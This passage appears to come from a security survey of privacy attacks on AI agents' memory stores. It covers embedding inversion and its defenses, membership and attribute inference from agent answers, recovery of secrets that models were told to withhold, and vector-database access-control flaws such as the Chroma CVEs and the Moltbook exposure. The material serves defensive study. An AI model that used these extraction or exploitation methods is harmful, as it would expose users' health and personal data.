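The attacker here had again trained on clean embeddings. A thief needs only noisy embeddings, without their texts, to learn to remove the noise as in the attack by Wang and colleagues, and he has plenty of them.

Noise at σ = 0.01 barely affected ALGEN. On embeddings from an OpenAI encoder, its ROUGE-L fell only from 38 to 36, presumably because a rough reconstruction needs only the general direction of an embedding. So noise that stops an exact reconstruction can still leave the topic exposed. At σ = 0.05, ROUGE-L fell to 21, but the embeddings also became much less useful. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on them to judge how two sentences relate logically, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 49.5%.

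#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy also adds randomness, but with a mathematical limit on what the result can reveal. In the version that Chen and colleagues tested, a random procedure *M* must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(x) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon\, d(x, x')} \, \Pr[M(x') \in O]$$

for any two embeddings *x* and *x'* at distance *d* and any set of possible outputs *O*. When ε is small, similar embeddings produce nearly the same outputs, so a thief can't tell which one lies behind the output he has.

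Chen and colleagues' tables suggest that differential privacy completely blocked the ALGEN attack. On film reviews embedded with OpenAI's encoder, it cut ALGEN's ROUGE-L from 20 to about 6, while random vectors scored 6.6. The paper nevertheless concludes that no defense it examined was effective, partly because ALGEN kept more than a quarter of its original score under differential privacy.

It also did not seem to reduce accuracy at the weakest setting, ε = 12, where a classifier labeled 94.5% of 200 reviews correctly, compared with 92% without protection. At ε = 1, accuracy fell to 50.5%, no better than chance.

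The good result at ε = 12 should not reassure an operator much. For two embeddings at distance 1, the formula allows one to be 163,000 times as likely as the other to produce a given output. If a classifier can still tell a good review from a bad one, the protected embedding still contains some of the review's meaning, which an attack designed for it might recover. Sorting reviews into two groups is also much easier than finding one appointment among thousands of records, so the test doesn't show how much the protection would worsen search.

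#### Secret transformations

An operator can instead change all embeddings without changing the search results. One proposal is to multiply every query and record embedding by a secret number. If the number is 5, (0.8, 0.6) becomes (4, 3). But an attacker can divide any vector by its own length, here 5, and get (0.8, 0.6) back without knowing the secret. Feng and colleagues therefore treat this defense as equivalent to no defense.

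A secret rotation is harder to undo. Rotating queries and records by the same matrix *T* preserves every dot product between them, so in principle the search loses no accuracy. *Ghost Vectors* tested this defense on 500 embeddings against an attacker who had broken into the server. The server has to keep *T*, so the attacker found it in the configuration files and reversed the rotation. Vec2text scored 7.3 on ROUGE-L with the rotation in place and 21.5 after it was reversed, about the same as the 20.7 without any defense.

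Someone who steals only the embeddings doesn't have *T* but may be able to infer it. ALGEN's map can correct for any fixed linear transformation if the embeddings in the leaked pairs were transformed the same way. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the entries in OpenAI embeddings, the attack's ROUGE-L fell only from 38 to 34, and a more general linear transformation reduced it to 32. With enough embeddings, a thief might not need pairs, because a rotation preserves exactly the pattern of similarities that vec2vec uses. Dar's version starts by looking for a rotation between two sets of embeddings.

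#### Encryption

Ordinary encryption hides how similar embeddings are to each other, so an attacker can't use those similarities, but a database can't search the encrypted embeddings directly either. The server usually has to decrypt them first, so encryption protects embeddings on a stolen disk if the thief doesn't have the key, but not those on a running server that an intruder controls or can query.

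*Ghost Vectors* recommends encrypting embeddings with AES, a standard cipher, and replacing the key at intervals. Once the old key is destroyed, an intruder who breaks in later can't read the embeddings encrypted with it. A rotation matrix can't offer this protection while the server still uses it. Encryption needn't reduce search accuracy, since the server decrypts the current embeddings exactly, but decryption takes some computing time.

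#### Shadow queries

Feng and colleagues' SHAQ takes a different approach and never stores a record's own embedding in the database. For each record, a language model writes ten varied questions or phrases that someone might use to look for it. The operator embeds these *shadow queries*, stores them in random order, and keeps a list of which record each belongs to. The system matches a user's query to the nearest shadow query, then uses the list to find the record. Someone who inverts a stored embedding recovers at best one shadow query.

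They assumed an attacker at the hosting company who can see all the stored embeddings and query the encoder. In the standard test, he runs vec2text on one embedding without knowing about the defense. In a harder one, he knows how SHAQ works, gathers the nine embeddings most similar to the first, inverts all ten and has the same language model combine them into a document. These are the averages over ten collections:

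| Defense | Search quality (NDCG) | Words recovered (ROUGE-1) | Words recovered by an attacker who knows the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1 | 91 | Not applicable |
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 42.9 | 40 | Not tested |
| Shadow queries | 41.5 | 27 | 34 |

Shadow queries protect better than noise here but reduce search quality slightly more. The operator also has to store ten embeddings per record and run a language model on each new record. The attack tests used only vec2text and one encoder, GTR-base, on texts cut to 32 tokens, so they don't show how well shadow queries would protect against ALGEN or protect longer records.

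The average drop in retrieval quality may understate the drop for an agent's memory. Of the ten collections, the Quora questions are the most like a store of short facts, and their NDCG fell from 91.5 to 85.2. A short record also has little content to divide among ten shadow queries. On Quora, the queries together contained 80% of the words in the original.

A single shadow query can also reveal the sensitive part of a record. For the cardiology appointment, the model might write "Is the user free on the morning of 12 May?" and "Does the user have a heart problem?", and an attacker would need to recover only the second.

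## Inferring stored memories from an agent's outputs

A memory is useful only if it changes what an assistant says or does. Someone who sees only the answers can therefore sometimes learn about a memory that the assistant never states, as the auditors could when they heard that Tuesday morning was impossible. An attacker needs an agent that has the victim's memories in its prompt and replies to the attacker, such as an assistant that deals with businesses on its user's behalf, an agent that colleagues share, or the user's own account on a borrowed phone. User isolation doesn't help in these cases because it only stops strangers from doing this through their own accounts.

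### Finding out whether a record exists

Membership inference tests whether a particular record is in an agent's memory store. Suppose a user's employer suspects that she has a heart condition, and writes the sentence "The user has a cardiology appointment on 12 May at 9:30". If he can establish that her assistant's store contains that record, he has learned something about her health even though he wrote the sentence himself, so the presence of a record can be as sensitive as its text.

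Asking the agent directly whether the record is true works poorly, because the agent may guess the answer from related memories. *MRMMIA* (Chen, Pang and Wang, 2026) uses five questions instead, which a language model writes from the suspected record. Each question asks about one detail, such as the date or the kind of doctor, and how the agent knows it. A second model scores each answer as 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, with high scores only if both the detail and the stated reason match the record. If the average passes a threshold, the attack predicts that the record is in the store. An agent with the cardiology record might score 1, 1, 0.67, 1 and 0.33, an average of 0.8. An agent that knows only about a family history of heart disease might guess some details without a good reason and average 0.2.

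Asking the agent for its reasons is essential. In one test, the store recorded that a credit card app sends out special offers, but not that the user gets her offers there. When asked directly, the agent treated the two as the same. When also asked for supporting information, it answered that she "likely" did, which marked the claim as an inference.

An attacker with more access can add further signals. With *K* questions, the full score is

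$$s = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big( r_i + \log \bar{p}_i + m_i \big)$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the score of answer *i*. With black-box access the attacker has only this term. Gray-box access adds the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which indicates the model's confidence. White-box access adds *m<sub>i</sub>*, the best match between the suspected record and the records that the agent retrieved.

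Chen and colleagues tested the attack on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using the Mem0 memory system and three collections of personal facts and conversations. The table gives the share of stored records that each attack detected while wrongly flagging 1% of absent records as stored.

| Collection | Best older attack, black-box | MRMMIA, black-box | MRMMIA, gray-box | MRMMIA, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
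| PerLTQA | 0% | 72% | 78% | 96% |
| LoCoMo | 0% | 45% | 56% | 88% |
| MSC | 43% | 84% | 87% | 99% |

The last column is the least worrying, since someone who can see the retrieved records can just read them. The black-box figures are for an attacker who has the exact wording of the record. When the attacker had only a paraphrase, the figures fell to 58%, 36% and 75%.

About half of the candidate records in these tests were in the store, and real guesses will often be less accurate. At the PerLTQA rates, a positive result raises the probability that a suspicion is correct from 10% to 89%, but from 1% to only 42%. The attack is therefore better suited to confirming a rumor than to testing for illnesses at random.

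#### Without asking about the record

The attacker may not have to mention the record to infer it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 do routine writing tasks with different selections of 15 facts from one user's profile in its context. They trained a classifier to infer from the text which facts had been in the context. It detected 64% of the facts that were present but also flagged 32% of those that were absent. A model that looked only for explicit mentions detected 8%, with 2.4% false alarms. At that same false alarm rate, the classifier detected 14%. So a memory can leave traces in a text that doesn't mention it, but an attacker who relied on one such text would often be wrong. Nobody has yet repeated the test with other profiles.

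Response times can also reveal a stored memory. Services often save the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins with the same text, which makes the reply start sooner. If users share this *prompt cache*, an attacker can send a guess at someone else's prompt and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that someone recently sent the same text. The attacker has to guess everything from the start of the prompt up to the memory, which is hard when personal details come late. Keeping a separate cache for each user prevents the attack, but the service then has to recompute text that many users have in common.

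### Inferring attributes from an agent's choices

Many personalized agents condense a user's history into a *user model*, such as a short profile or a list of numbers, to make decisions. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* that an outsider can work out much of the content, even though the original sentences are no longer there to extract. The attacker is someone the agent is supposed to deal with, such as a service provider, and sends only ordinary requests.

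The attack, UMPeek, starts from a choice the agent makes that the request left open. Suppose the attacker asks for a restaurant without mentioning diet, and the agent suggests vegetarian places. The attacker hypothesizes that the user is vegetarian, then repeats the request to see whether the agent makes the same choice. The pattern might still be specific to restaurant requests, so the attacker next asks the agent to arrange catering. Vegetarian catering supports the hypothesis, and a meat-heavy menu counts against it. The attacker picks each new request to distinguish between the remaining explanations, and keeps only claims that at least one of the agent's choices supports and none contradicts.

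UMPeek's claims matched the stored facts with an F1 of 0.62 across four benchmarks and three memory systems, using up to 16 follow-up requests. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong claims and missed facts. The best older attack scored 0.10. ADAM, which did well at extracting records from a shared log, scored 0.002 because there was no text for it to extract in these tests. The choice of questions mattered more than their number. In a smaller comparison, UMPeek scored 0.65, while a fixed series of about as many questions scored 0.28.

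Li and colleagues also tested Google's Memory Bank, Amazon's AgentCore and the hosted version of Mem0, using invented users and at most three requests per fact. UMPeek averaged 0.50, against 0.18 for the next-best attack. When the attacker asked for lesser-known places in Iceland, for example, the agent mostly recommended spots that suit photographers, which revealed the user's hobby. The test used only 20 facts per service, and the researchers had first confirmed that all of them were in memory. It therefore shows how often an attacker can extract a retained fact, but not how much of a person's history is exposed. Services may retain little of that history. OpenClaw, a personal agent that the researchers tested separately, had kept only 28 of 206 facts.

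Most of these facts are preferences, which are often harmless. But an agent that steers its user toward low-salt meals and hotels near a hospital could reveal a heart condition in the same way.

### How personalized replies draw out more

Attribute inference also gets easier as the memory store grows, and the assistant's replies contribute to that growth. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated 300 users with 24 attributes each, such as income, disability and health insurance, taken from US census records. Each user had 80 conversations with an assistant that either could or could not consult its memory. In both cases the software saved a summary of every conversation, and a model then tried to infer the attributes from the summaries.

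The model got 59% of the attributes right on average with memory on and 53% with it off. The cause was a loop in which the assistant's use of stored information led users to disclose more. For example, a user mentions her changing shifts, and in a later conversation the assistant's advice assumes she works shifts. She confirms it and adds a detail, which goes into the next summary. When the researchers removed the assistant's mentions of an attribute from its replies, later disclosures fell by about twice as much as the effect on the user's next message would predict.

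Users can't easily avoid revealing their attributes by keeping quiet. In simulations where users avoided stating their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss it 14 percentage points more often than those with it. After a refusal, the model tended to guess that the user was uninsured. The guess was sometimes wrong, but a user who corrects it directly reveals the true value.

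In a pilot, eight people talked to an assistant whose memory was on for half of 30 sessions. They had agreed not to state eight basic personal attributes, but by the end the model had correctly inferred three to six of them for each person. For all eight people, it inferred more attributes for the first time in sessions with memory than in sessions without. This supports the idea that memory helps the model infer attributes, but eight people are too few to measure how much.

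Kaneko and colleagues measured what someone could infer after obtaining the stored record, so their results don't show what an outsider could learn from the replies alone. Their remedy is still useful because it reduces what every other attack can find. They told the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask about the user's attributes unless the user raised them. In the two models tested, the share of correct inferences fell from 56% to 51% and from 60% to 55%, about the level without memory, and the answers were just as helpful.

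### Recovering hidden text

#### From next-token probabilities

Before a language model writes each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but they depend on the whole prompt. If the prompt contains the cardiology record, "heart" may become slightly more likely even in a sentence about lunch. *Language model inversion* uses these probabilities to reconstruct the prompt.

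Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, trained a second model on prompts paired with the next-token probabilities they produced. Given only those probabilities for a hidden prompt, it recovered 27% of Llama 2 prompts exactly, with a token F1 of 78 out of 100. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the probabilities at several successive tokens. When an attack model trained on probabilities from 16 tokens received them from 32, its recovery rate rose by 5 to 27 percentage points.

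An interface that hides token probabilities may still reveal them if it offers *logit bias*, a setting that lets developers make chosen tokens more likely. Suppose the most likely token has a log-probability of −1 and "heart" has −9. The model will write "heart" once the attacker adds a bias of just over 8, so the attacker can find the difference between the two log-probabilities by trying different values until the output changes. Doing this for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, with 16 attempts each, takes about half a million requests. Providers can prevent this by removing the setting as well as the probabilities.

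#### From text alone

An attacker may have only the agent's output text. An attack model that Morris and colleagues trained on written answers recovered no prompts exactly, though its token F1 was 65. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) concluded in *GPT, But Backwards* that no existing method reliably recovered the input from output text or scores alone. Their own method, which uses the model's raw scores for each token, recovered natural text of up to 17 tokens.

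Newer attacks try to recover prompts from written answers. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) assumes that the attacker also has the underlying model. *PTP* (2026) needs no such access and trains a model to generate text backward, from the answer to the prompt. It looks for a prompt that could have produced the answer, but often many prompts could have. For example, an agent could answer "Any morning except Tuesday" whether its memory lists a Tuesday visit to a cardiologist or to a dentist. A prompt filled with memories is also much longer than the prompts in the 2023 experiments, which had at most 64 tokens, so these results don't show that an outsider could reconstruct a whole memory summary.

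#### Secrets that a model refuses to reveal

In a second experiment, Fairoze and colleagues tested short secrets. They put a random number into the instructions of eight commercial models and told the models never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then gave the models harmless tasks, such as listing random numbers of the same length, and trained a small model to guess the secret from the answers. An attacker can produce the training data by putting secrets of their own into the same public model's instructions.

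The attack recovered two-digit numbers every time on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit numbers, it recovered the whole number in 82% of cases on Claude and 44% on Gemini, while the outputs of GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast revealed nothing. For eight-digit numbers, the best result was 41% of individual digits correct, compared with 10% by chance. These figures are for the task and number of answers that revealed the most for each model.

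The attack probably works because the models avoid the number they were told to keep secret. If a model lists 1,000 random two-digit numbers and 47 never appears, 47 is probably the secret. When the context held other numbers of the same length, the attack recovered only the secret one. On Claude Opus 4.6, the attack did no better than chance against a one-line request for secrecy but recovered 64% of digits against a long, emphatic policy. Avoidance doesn't fully explain the leaks, since GPT-5.4 avoided its secret more than Opus did but revealed less.

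Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, found the same weakness in an open model, Qwen3-8B. The attacker, who has a copy of the model, inserts each possible PIN into the prompt and calculates how likely the model would then have been to write the lists he saw. From about 20 lists, with any that contained the PIN or a close variant removed, the attack identified 24 of 50 four-digit PINs exactly. Stricter secrecy instructions helped, unlike with Opus. In an easier test with five options, they cut the attack's accuracy from 79% to 44%, still well above the 20% expected by chance.

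Both experiments used random digits of known length and tasks that produce numbers. In the first experiment, open-ended writing revealed almost nothing about the digits. The attack in the second requires the prompt's wording, or something close to it, which for a real assistant would include the user's other memories. These methods put a PIN in a memory store at risk, but so far a sentence about a cardiologist is much more likely to leak through a well-chosen question.

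### Whether refusing to repeat memories is enough

Refusal stops an agent from repeating a record word for word, but not from showing that the record influenced it. Chen and colleagues told their agent not to reveal, paraphrase, confirm or deny any memory, and black-box detection on PerLTQA fell only from 72% to 69%. A larger model might follow the instruction better. But if it refuses to discuss a heart clinic appointment and says that there is no dental appointment, the difference reveals that it has a record of the first. A refusal protects a record only if the agent refuses in the same way when no such record exists.

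Hiding probabilities has no downside for most users and makes the original inversion attack harder, but not impossible. Morris and colleagues found that an attacker who sees only text can still recover enough of the probabilities by sending enough requests. Hiding them barely affects MRMMIA, as the small gap between the black-box and gray-box columns shows, and doesn't affect UMPeek, which never uses them. Someone with their own copy of an open model can also still calculate them.

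Query limits help most against attacks that combine weak signals. In preliminary tests on 12 PINs, Bhardwaj and colleagues identified none of the PINs from up to three lists and half of them from 20. But MRMMIA needs only five questions per record, and UMPeek did well with three requests, so a limit low enough to stop them would also stop ordinary conversations.

Withholding a memory from the prompt is the only complete protection. If *o* is the output, *q* the request and *m* the memory, the output reveals nothing about the memory when

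$$P(o \mid q, m) = P(o \mid q)$$

for every possible output. The same equation says that the memory made no difference to the user either. Li and colleagues tested a compromise that compares each choice with the one the agent would have made without personalization, and withholds choices that reveal too much. UMPeek's score fell to 0.19, compared with 0.32 under PrivacyChecker, which judges each response separately. But on one benchmark of personal recommendations, the agent's own score was 0.48 with the stricter defense and 0.66 with PrivacyChecker.

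The loss is smaller for information that the model doesn't need to do its job. Ordinary software can enter a PIN or password without putting it in the prompt. If a calendar assistant receives only the busy hours, the auditors can't learn about her cardiologist appointment from it, whatever questions they ask. They would still learn that she is busy on Tuesday morning, because that is what they asked.

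## Memory stores exposed by access-control and configuration mistakes

Someone who can query a memory store directly can read the record of the cardiology appointment instead of inferring it from an assistant's answers. Before returning that record, a service should check that the request is allowed to reach the database, that it comes from a known account, and that this account may read the record. Operators have made mistakes with each of these checks.

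### Databases that answer anyone

Chroma, an open-source vector database, doesn't require a login unless the operator turns one on. A Chroma server with a public internet address and default settings therefore accepts requests from anyone who finds it.

In April 2025, the security company UpGuard (2025) found 1,170 such servers. It requested a list of each server's collections, which are named groups of records, and then tried to read them. It got data from 406 servers (35%). The rest returned a login error or held no data, so probably more than 406 servers had no password.

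Most of the 406 servers seemed to belong to people trying out the software and held little of interest. But 32% had five or more collections, which suggests real use, and one had 4,315. One server, which appeared to belong to an e-commerce service, contained customer support chats. The owner had probably added them so that a chatbot could learn from earlier answers, which is also the purpose of an agent's log of past questions.

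UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us* (2025) describes the first reported leak from a Chroma database. The database belonged to My Jedai, a small Russian company whose customers build chatbots from their own documents. Its 341 collections included workplace chats with names and times, and survey answers from 571 people in a program for designers run by the Australian company Canva. The answers came with e-mail addresses and described the designers' work and complaints. UpGuard notified My Jedai on 1 May 2025, and the company secured the database by the next day. The designers had given their answers to Canva and had probably never heard of My Jedai, so they had no way to protect themselves.

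Orca Security also found exposed servers running Weaviate and Milvus, which are vector databases like Chroma. Besides embeddings, it found credentials, medical records and biometric data on exposed servers.

#### Why the default matters

Chroma's documentation strongly recommends a login for public-facing servers, but operators have to read the advice and act on it. UpGuard notes that Elasticsearch, an older search database, also once left out logins because its makers thought the web application in front of it should handle them. They changed this after frequent leaks.

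Requiring a login by default protects operators who never read the manual, and they are the most likely to expose a server. It mildly inconveniences developers who only want to try the software on a laptop. A database could avoid this inconvenience by requiring a login only when it accepts connections from other computers.

An open database usually lets strangers write as well as read. UpGuard showed on its own database that an attacker could delete correct documents and replace them with ones that direct users to his website. In a memory store, the attacker could add a false note that the user keeps copies of her schedules on his server, without having to trick the assistant into saving it.

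#### Files and chat histories

Assistants also keep files, such as documents users upload. Cloud providers store these in *buckets*, and an operator can make a whole bucket public with one setting. Anyone who has a file's address can then download it. If the bucket also publishes a list of its contents, people can find the files without being given an address. UpGuard expects makers of AI products to repeat the mistakes that left thousands of buckets misconfigured.

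In January 2025, researchers said the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left sensitive information exposed, including users' chat histories (Nolan, 2025). DeepSeek's app had just reached the top of Apple's App Store.

In October 2026, 302.ai, an aggregator that offers many companies' models in one place, exposed millions of files. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, describes a database left unprotected on the internet. Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, puts the count at 17.6 million and reports that the files included private AI chats and business documents. Neither count measures how many people the leak affected, since one user can have thousands of files.

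Aggregators add a risk that users may overlook. If an aggregator keeps its own copy of the chats, a user who chose a model from a company with good security still depends on the aggregator's settings.

### A login check that comes too late

*ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026) describes a flaw that lets an attacker without an account take over Chroma's Python server, even when the server requires a password. The security company HiddenLayer, where Tonglet works, published the flaw on 18 May 2026 as CVE-2026-45829.

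The flaw arises because Chroma lets the person creating a collection choose its encoder. The server fetches the encoder from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and some models there come with programs that have to run when the model loads. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker publishes a model that contains his own program.
2. He asks the server to create a collection with this model as the encoder, and supplies no password.
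3. The server downloads the model and runs the program.
4. The server checks for a login, finds none and rejects the request.

The operator sees only a failed request, but the attacker's program can read everything the server can, including stored records and the keys to other services. Rules about which tenant may read which record don't stop the attacker, because he now controls the database software instead of sending requests to it.

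Two separate mistakes make this possible. The server accepts an unknown user's choice of model, and it acts on that choice before checking the user's identity. Tonglet recommends moving the login check to the start and discarding the settings that let a model run its own code.

Moving the check would not be enough. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3814* (September 2026) describes a related flaw that an attacker can exploit after logging in, if the account has permission to update a collection. One dishonest customer of a shared service could use it to run a program on the server that holds everyone's records.

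#### How many servers are at risk

Tonglet searched for exposed Chroma servers with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found that 73% ran version 1.0.0 or later. The flaw, which lets an attacker take over a server, first appeared in that version, but many of these servers may be safe from it. Since version 1.0.0, Chroma's usual start command and official Docker images (ready-made installations) have run a newer server, written in the programming language Rust, that doesn't have the flaw.

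HiddenLayer first reported the problem to Chroma on 17 February 2026. It tried again in February, March and April, and says it got no response. In mid-November, OSV's *Vulnerability Database* still listed no fix. Until there is one, Tonglet advises operators to use the Rust server or to let only trusted computers connect to the Python one. Restricting connections also protects a database without a password, so it is the better first step for anyone unsure which mistakes they have made.

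### Logins and keys that anyone can get

Requiring a login doesn't protect records from strangers if they can easily get one. The app Chat & Ask AI stored its data with Firebase, Google's platform for building mobile apps. 404 Media reports that Firebase's default settings make it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user, and that in many apps authenticated users can access the stored data.

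An independent researcher who goes by Harry could read 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of the app. The database held users' complete chat histories, along with timestamps, the model they used and the name they had given the chatbot. Harry copied and analyzed a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users.

According to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*, Harry alerted the app's maker, Codeway, on 20 January 2026, and the company fixed the mistake in all its apps within hours. Hackread adds that the database may have been open for a long time and that it is hard to tell whether anyone else copied it. Harry also tested 200 iPhone apps and found the same flaw in 103 of them. The share among all apps may differ, but so many failures suggest that the default settings are part of the cause.

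Bondu, an AI toy company, made a similar mistake with a web portal. OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, reports that anyone with a Gmail account could read more than 50,000 logs of children's conversations with the toy. The portal could identify each visitor by name but didn't restrict the logs to the people entitled to see them. The company has since fixed the flaw.

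Programs log in with keys instead of passwords, and a key can leak. AnythingLLM, an application for chatting with one's own documents, exposed the key to its database through a flaw registered as CVE-2026-24477. Anyone with such a key can usually do whatever the application can do, and their requests are indistinguishable from the application's. Installing the corrected software stops the leak, but a stolen key keeps working until the operator replaces it.

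### Missing row-level rules: Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, stored its data in a database hosted by Supabase. Its web page sent every visitor's browser a database key, which was needed to load posts. This kind of key is meant to be public, and sharing it is safe if the database has *row-level rules*, which specify who may read or change each row of a table.

With such a rule on a table of messages, a request for all messages returns only those that the requester sent or received. The database adds this condition to every query, even if the web page's programmer forgot it. Without the rule, the same request returns everyone's messages.

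Moltbook had no such rules. *Hacking Moltbook* describes how Wiz researchers found the public key within minutes of looking at the website's code and used it to read the whole database. It contained about 4.75 million records, including 1.5 million agents' access tokens, 35,000 e-mail addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. An attacker with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent. Some conversations contained keys for OpenAI's service, so the mistake also exposed accounts outside Moltbook.

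These were posts and messages rather than an assistant's memories, but agents read both in much the same way. The researchers could also change existing posts, so an attacker could have edited a popular post to deliver an indirect prompt injection to thousands of agents.

#### Four fixes in three hours

Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January 2026, and Moltbook finished securing the database at 1:00 the next morning. The repair took four rounds:

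| Time of fix (UTC) | What Moltbook secured | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| 23:29 | Agents, their owners and site administrators | Private messages and other tables |
| 0:13 | Private messages, notifications, votes and follows | Changes to posts |
| 0:44 | Changes to posts | Three tables that Wiz had not yet found |
| 1:00 | All remaining tables | Nothing known |

The fixes were impressively fast, but their sequence shows how easily an operator can stop too early. After the second round, a test of whether strangers could read private messages would have passed, even though anyone could still rewrite the posts. One of the last tables found held 29,631 email addresses of people waiting for a new product. Each table needs its own read and write rules, including tables that developers add later.

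Moltbook's founder said he had AI write all of the code. Wiz says AI coding tools don't yet account for access controls on a developer's behalf, and suggests that the tools enable row-level rules by default when they set up a Supabase database. That would help more than a warning, which a founder who doesn't read the code may not see.

Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same mistake independently. Wiz deleted the data it had accessed but doesn't say whether anyone else copied it. Because two parties found the mistake in such a short time, Moltbook's users would be unwise to assume that nobody else did.

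### The right login and somebody else's record

The innermost mistake affects services that correctly identify their users. Suppose Alice and Bob are customers of the same service, and Bob requests one of Alice's records by its identifier, as he might request one of his own. The service confirms that Bob has an account, then returns the record without checking whose it is.

The missing check is easy to write down. If *i* is the requested identifier and *M<sub>u</sub>* again stands for the records of user *u*, the service should return a record *m* only when

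$$\text{id}(m) = i \quad \text{and} \quad m \in M_u$$

The faulty version tests only the first condition. To get Alice's record, Bob has to request it by its identifier, whereas a similarity search without a tenant filter may return it to him by accident.

#### Chroma's tenants

HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) describes this mistake in Chroma, which lets operators divide a server among tenants. Anyone with a login who knows a collection's identifier can read, change or delete the collection, whichever tenant owns it. Chroma has a tenant filter but skips it when the request contains an identifier. A programmer's comment gives the reason: "Given an id, we can uniquely identify the collection". The identifier does specify the collection, but the server still needs to check that the user is allowed to access it.

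Bob also has to learn the identifier. If it is a standard random one, it has 122 random bits, so there are

$$2^{122} \approx 5.3 \times 10^{36}$$

possibilities. At a billion guesses per second, trying them all would take more than 10<sup>20</sup> years. But developers don't usually treat identifiers as secrets. They can turn up in log files, error messages and web addresses. A contractor who once worked on Alice's collection may also have noted its identifier, and with any account on the same server he could go on reading the collection after she had withdrawn his access.

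HiddenLayer published three related flaws on 12 June 2026. The first is the same mistake in Chroma's Rust code, so an operator who switches to the Rust server to avoid a takeover still has no reliable separation between tenants. HiddenLayer says, based on the source code, that Chroma's hosted service, Chroma Cloud, uses a database query with this fault. It describes no test of the live service, where another layer of software might check the tenant.

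The other two flaws affect the component that decides what a user may do. OSV's *CVE-2026-45831* (2026) explains that Chroma's role-based permission system checks whether a user has a permission, but not which tenant it applies to. If Bob may delete records in his own tenant, the system also lets him delete records in other tenants. HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026) describes the other flaw, in which the older version of Chroma's interface leaves the tenant blank when it requests a permission check. Operators can't switch the older interface off, and installing a better permission system wouldn't help, because that system still wouldn't receive the tenant.

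| Flaw | What goes wrong | What the attacker needs | Affected code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-45829 | Server runs a model's program before the login check | A connection to the server | Python |
| PYSEC-2026-3814 | Server runs a model's program when a user updates a collection | A login with permission to update | Python |
| CVE-2026-45830 | Lookup by identifier ignores the tenant | A login and the identifier | Python |
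| CVE-2026-8828 | Lookup by identifier ignores the tenant | A login and the identifier | Rust |
| CVE-2026-45831 | Permission check ignores the tenant | A login with the permission | Python |
| CVE-2026-45832 | Older interface leaves the tenant blank | A login and the identifier | Python |

The four cross-tenant flaws are less severe than the server takeover because they matter only if tenants who don't trust each other share a server, and many companies run Chroma only for themselves. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832*, the company's AI products include an affected version of Chroma but don't run the vulnerable server by default. If a service does keep many customers' memories on one Chroma server, the flaws remove the main barrier between those customers. OSV's *CVE-2026-45830* (2026), updated on 28 October, lists version 1.5.9 as affected and names no fixed version.

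#### Groups within one company

The same mistake can occur between groups inside one tenant. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found it in MemClaw, the memory service whose search leaked records between agents. The researchers divided 24 agents into four groups of six. In each group, one agent stored a secret for its group and another for itself alone, and every agent then tried to get all eight secrets.

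The test paired each of 24 agents with each of eight secrets, for 192 attempts. Four of the secrets were each open to a group of six agents, and the other four were each private to one agent, so 28 attempts should have succeeded and 164 should have failed. When the researchers requested the secrets by identifier, all 164 forbidden attempts succeeded. However, they used a key authorized to read all of the company's records, so this result alone doesn't prove a fault.

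They therefore repeated the direct read with keys for individual agents. MemClaw gives each agent a trust level, and an agent needs level 2 to read another group's records. An agent at level 1 got such a record anyway. The service had correctly worked out which agent was asking, then ignored the answer and checked only the company. The researchers found this on 30 May 2026, MemClaw's developers fixed it on 31 May, and a larger test the same day confirmed the fix:

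| Agent and record | Should the read succeed? | 30 May | 31 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, another group's record | No | Succeeded | 0 of 36 succeeded |
| Level 2, another group's record | Yes | Succeeded | 36 of 36 succeeded |
| Record of the agent's own group | Yes | Succeeded | 12 of 12 succeeded |

When someone requests a forbidden record, the service now replies that the record doesn't exist. This is better than replying that access is denied, which would confirm that the record is in the store and make membership inference trivial.

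The researchers report no such fix for search, which returned the secret in 72 of the 164 forbidden attempts (the 44% mentioned earlier). Twenty of the 164 were attempts to find a colleague's private secret within the same group, so some of the 72 leaks may not have crossed a group boundary. Even if all 20 succeeded, at least 52 of the 144 attempts across groups also succeeded, or 36%.

These searches also used the company-wide key, with a request to limit the results to one group. The limit didn't work reliably, but agents searching with their own keys might have found less. According to the paper, the repaired direct read applies the filter that search already had, and it blocked everything it should have when agents used their own keys. The paper reports no search test with such keys, so a company that wants to keep its finance records from its support agents would have to run one.

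Some of the researchers work for the company that makes MemClaw, but they published its faults, which makes the results more credible. They had only one tenant, so they couldn't test whether one company can read another's records. According to the paper, the service rejects such requests, but the researchers left confirming this to future work.

### What each control stops

#### Separate databases and namespaces

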